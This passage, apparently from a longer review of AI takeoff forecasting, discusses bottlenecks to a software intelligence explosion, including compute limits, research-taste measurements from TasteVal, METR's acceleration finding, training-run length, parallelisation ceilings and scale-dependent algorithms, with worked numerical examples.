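Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a loop could meet the condition for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only the second. Reducing that process's computation tenfold cuts the total from 100 to 55. Reducing it a thousandfold still leaves the total just above 50, so overall efficiency can never more than double. They expect AI to help most where people can easily check the results, such as in making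 code run faster, and less in designing new architectures. The result could be a series of growth spurts, each ending when the remaining work is of a kind AI does badly.

### Research taste and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, also makes progress depend on research effort, but it gives a large role to *research taste*, or skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it multiplies the value of scarce computing. A *taste-only singularity* in this model is a takeoff driven by improving taste alone.

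*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of taste, the ability to design and interpret experiments. It gave 20 AI models eight research problems, with up to 40 hours on a single chip for each attempt. The models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote all the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best expert attempt on each problem became the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing than the experts to reach a given score (95 percent interval, 1.15 to 4.37).

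This measure of taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

The worked example shows why the change is so large. If effort is taste multiplied by a fixed amount of computing, efficiency cancels out, and m equals the growth rate of taste divided by the past growth rate of research effort. If taste doubles every three months, it grows 16-fold a year, and if effort has been tripling each year, m is about 2.5. At the earlier pace, with taste doubling every 14 months, m was about 0.5.

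The 2.5 figure warrants caution. Taste improved while laboratories were also training larger models, and part of that improvement would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing. Research effort also probably grew more than threefold in 2026, which would lower the ratio. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which suit AI better than much of real research does. They also scored the models by the quality of their final results, regardless of computing used, and found no acceleration, with performance doubling every 14.6 months throughout. They describe their use of the AI Futures Model as naive, and the jump to 88 percent mainly shows how strongly such forecasts depend on a quantity that researchers have only begun to measure.

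### Earlier automation or a stronger loop

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled could change a takeoff forecast in two ways. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it strong evidence that full automation is nearer than it seemed, since AI may already be speeding up research a lot. Davidson considers it only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that with computing held fixed. In the worked example, earlier automation would bring the jump forward, and stronger acceleration afterward would mean a higher m.

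Davidson divides the loop into stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces more capable AI. The METR report changed his view of the first stage most, because research labour grew much more than he would have expected from about two years' worth of improvement on the capability index.

He changed his mind less about how much extra labour adds to total effort. Progress sped up even though training computation grew no faster than before, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without extra computing. But computing could still limit the total speed-up to several times today's pace, and a doubling of the pace is too small to test that.

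People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration need another explanation for it. If research labour grew less than METR thinks, either each unit of effort now produces more progress, which strengthens the last stage of the loop, or hiring and growth in computing power for experiments sped up considerably. Davidson concludes that an accelerating takeoff has become more likely but "could still go either way".

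### Training runs that take months

Training a leading model is the clearest example of a step that extra researchers can't speed up. Chan and colleagues note that it can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence on how much this would slow a takeoff.

Suppose the laboratory in the worked example can update its AI researchers only once every three months, and effort stays constant between updates. With m at 1.2, efficiency rises about 790-fold in the first year, whereas the continuous formula diverges by the middle of that year. With m at 0.8, efficiency rises 74-fold, compared with 330-fold under the continuous formula. With monthly updates and m at 1.2, the gain is about 16 million-fold. For forecasting the first year, the time between updates matters at least as much as whether m is a little above or below 1.

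A laboratory might respond by making its training runs shorter. It could also keep improving a finished model through post-training, which can be much quicker than training a new one. Davidson and Houlden tested the first response in a version of their simulation where training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. The laboratory then uses some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner instead of making the model more capable. The probability of making three years of progress in one year hardly changed.

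That test assumes training can keep getting shorter, but Ord doubts that any useful part of the loop can shrink indefinitely. Redesigning the software around a fixed model takes very little time, but the gains would probably run out quickly. He thinks it plausible that progress would speed up for a while, settle into a much faster but steady exponential once the loop was as short as possible, and eventually level off. The middle phase would look like a time-indexed law again, with a constant percentage gain per year, because the number of updates in a year could no longer increase.

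### Too few chips for experiments

A shortage of chips could also stall a takeoff if extra labour adds little without more large experiments, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed.

The best reply is probably that better researchers need fewer experiments. In the TasteVal tests, the model and the experts ran one experiment at a time on the same chip, so needing 2.3 times less computing also meant finishing in less than half the time. Better taste can therefore ease a chip shortage and shorten the wait for results. It is less clear that this skill carries over from problems that fit on one chip to experiments that need thousands.

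### Limits on working in parallel

Most takeoff models use a constant λ, so doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether a laboratory has a thousand of them or a billion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. He imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next.

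Trammell therefore assumes a limit on how much research effort a field can use at once. The limit depends on *parallelisation technology*, his term for tools that let people or AI systems divide work, run it simultaneously and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. The limit rises when someone invents better tools.

In the worked example where m is 1.2, available effort grows as A^1.2. Suppose the ceiling on usable effort grows as A^k. If k is 1.2 or more, the ceiling need never limit effort, and the earlier results hold. If k is between 1 and 1.2, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If k is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially, at a constant rate that is faster than before automation. If the ceiling never rose above 100 times the laboratory's old research effort, the gain in the first year would be about 100-fold.

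Historical estimates of r don't reveal k. Trammell thinks the ceiling has rarely mattered because researchers were usually the scarcer input. Automation could make them the more abundant input within months, and then the old data would no longer apply.

There are good reasons to expect that a large number of AI researchers could usefully work together. They can start with identical knowledge and share their notes and code without years of training, and Trammell himself expects a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. They can also become more capable, which isn't subject to the same limit as adding more of them. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks laboratories will eventually be able to train more varied AI researchers,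 though today's are much less varied than a human team.

He also proposes measuring the effect directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period and seeing when the extra ones stop helping. Until someone does this on a large scale, the ceiling could be anywhere from slightly above current research effort to far beyond what any laboratory could reach.

### Gains that depend on bigger training runs

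The last objection is that r itself would be lower with fixed hardware, because many algorithms save more computation in larger training runs. Forethought calculates from the results of Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months while training runs were growing, but would have doubled only about every 13 months at a fixed size of 10^18 operations. If research effort tripled every year, r would be about 1.1 at the first rate and 0.6 at the second. Most of the progress behind the slower rate came from a single invention, the transformer, so that rate is a poor guide to steady progress at any scale.

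Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms help only up to a level that depends on training computation. In this version, progress stops when a laboratory stops expanding its training runs, however many AI researchers it has.

But they also suggest that researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that suit small runs, as universities already do to some extent. Forethought adds that if each scale has its own useful algorithms, past rates are a less reliable guide, and future progress could be faster or slower than they imply. If a takeoff began after much larger training runs had become possible, researchers might find many methods that don't work at all today.

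In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Davidson accepts that scale dependence inflates r but argues that the effect is probably small. The size of the error depends on how much training runs grew between when a method was discovered and when its benefit was measured. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the previous generation, which leaves little time for training runs to grow.

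He gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and another in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should also train a model with the 2026 algorithms on the 2025 budget. If matching that smaller model with the 2025 algorithms takes 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the gain at constant scale is 2.5-fold.

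The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it could move r from above 1 to below it. If effort tripled over the same year, r would fall from about 1.1 to 0.8. If r is near 2, the same correction would leave it well above 1. Davidson asks companies to publish both measurements, which would show how large the correction is.

The correction, like the experiments that retrain old models, can't show how many algorithms researchers would have found if training runs had never grown. Davidson had written eight days earlier, in his comments on the METR report, that progress might be much slower without that growth.
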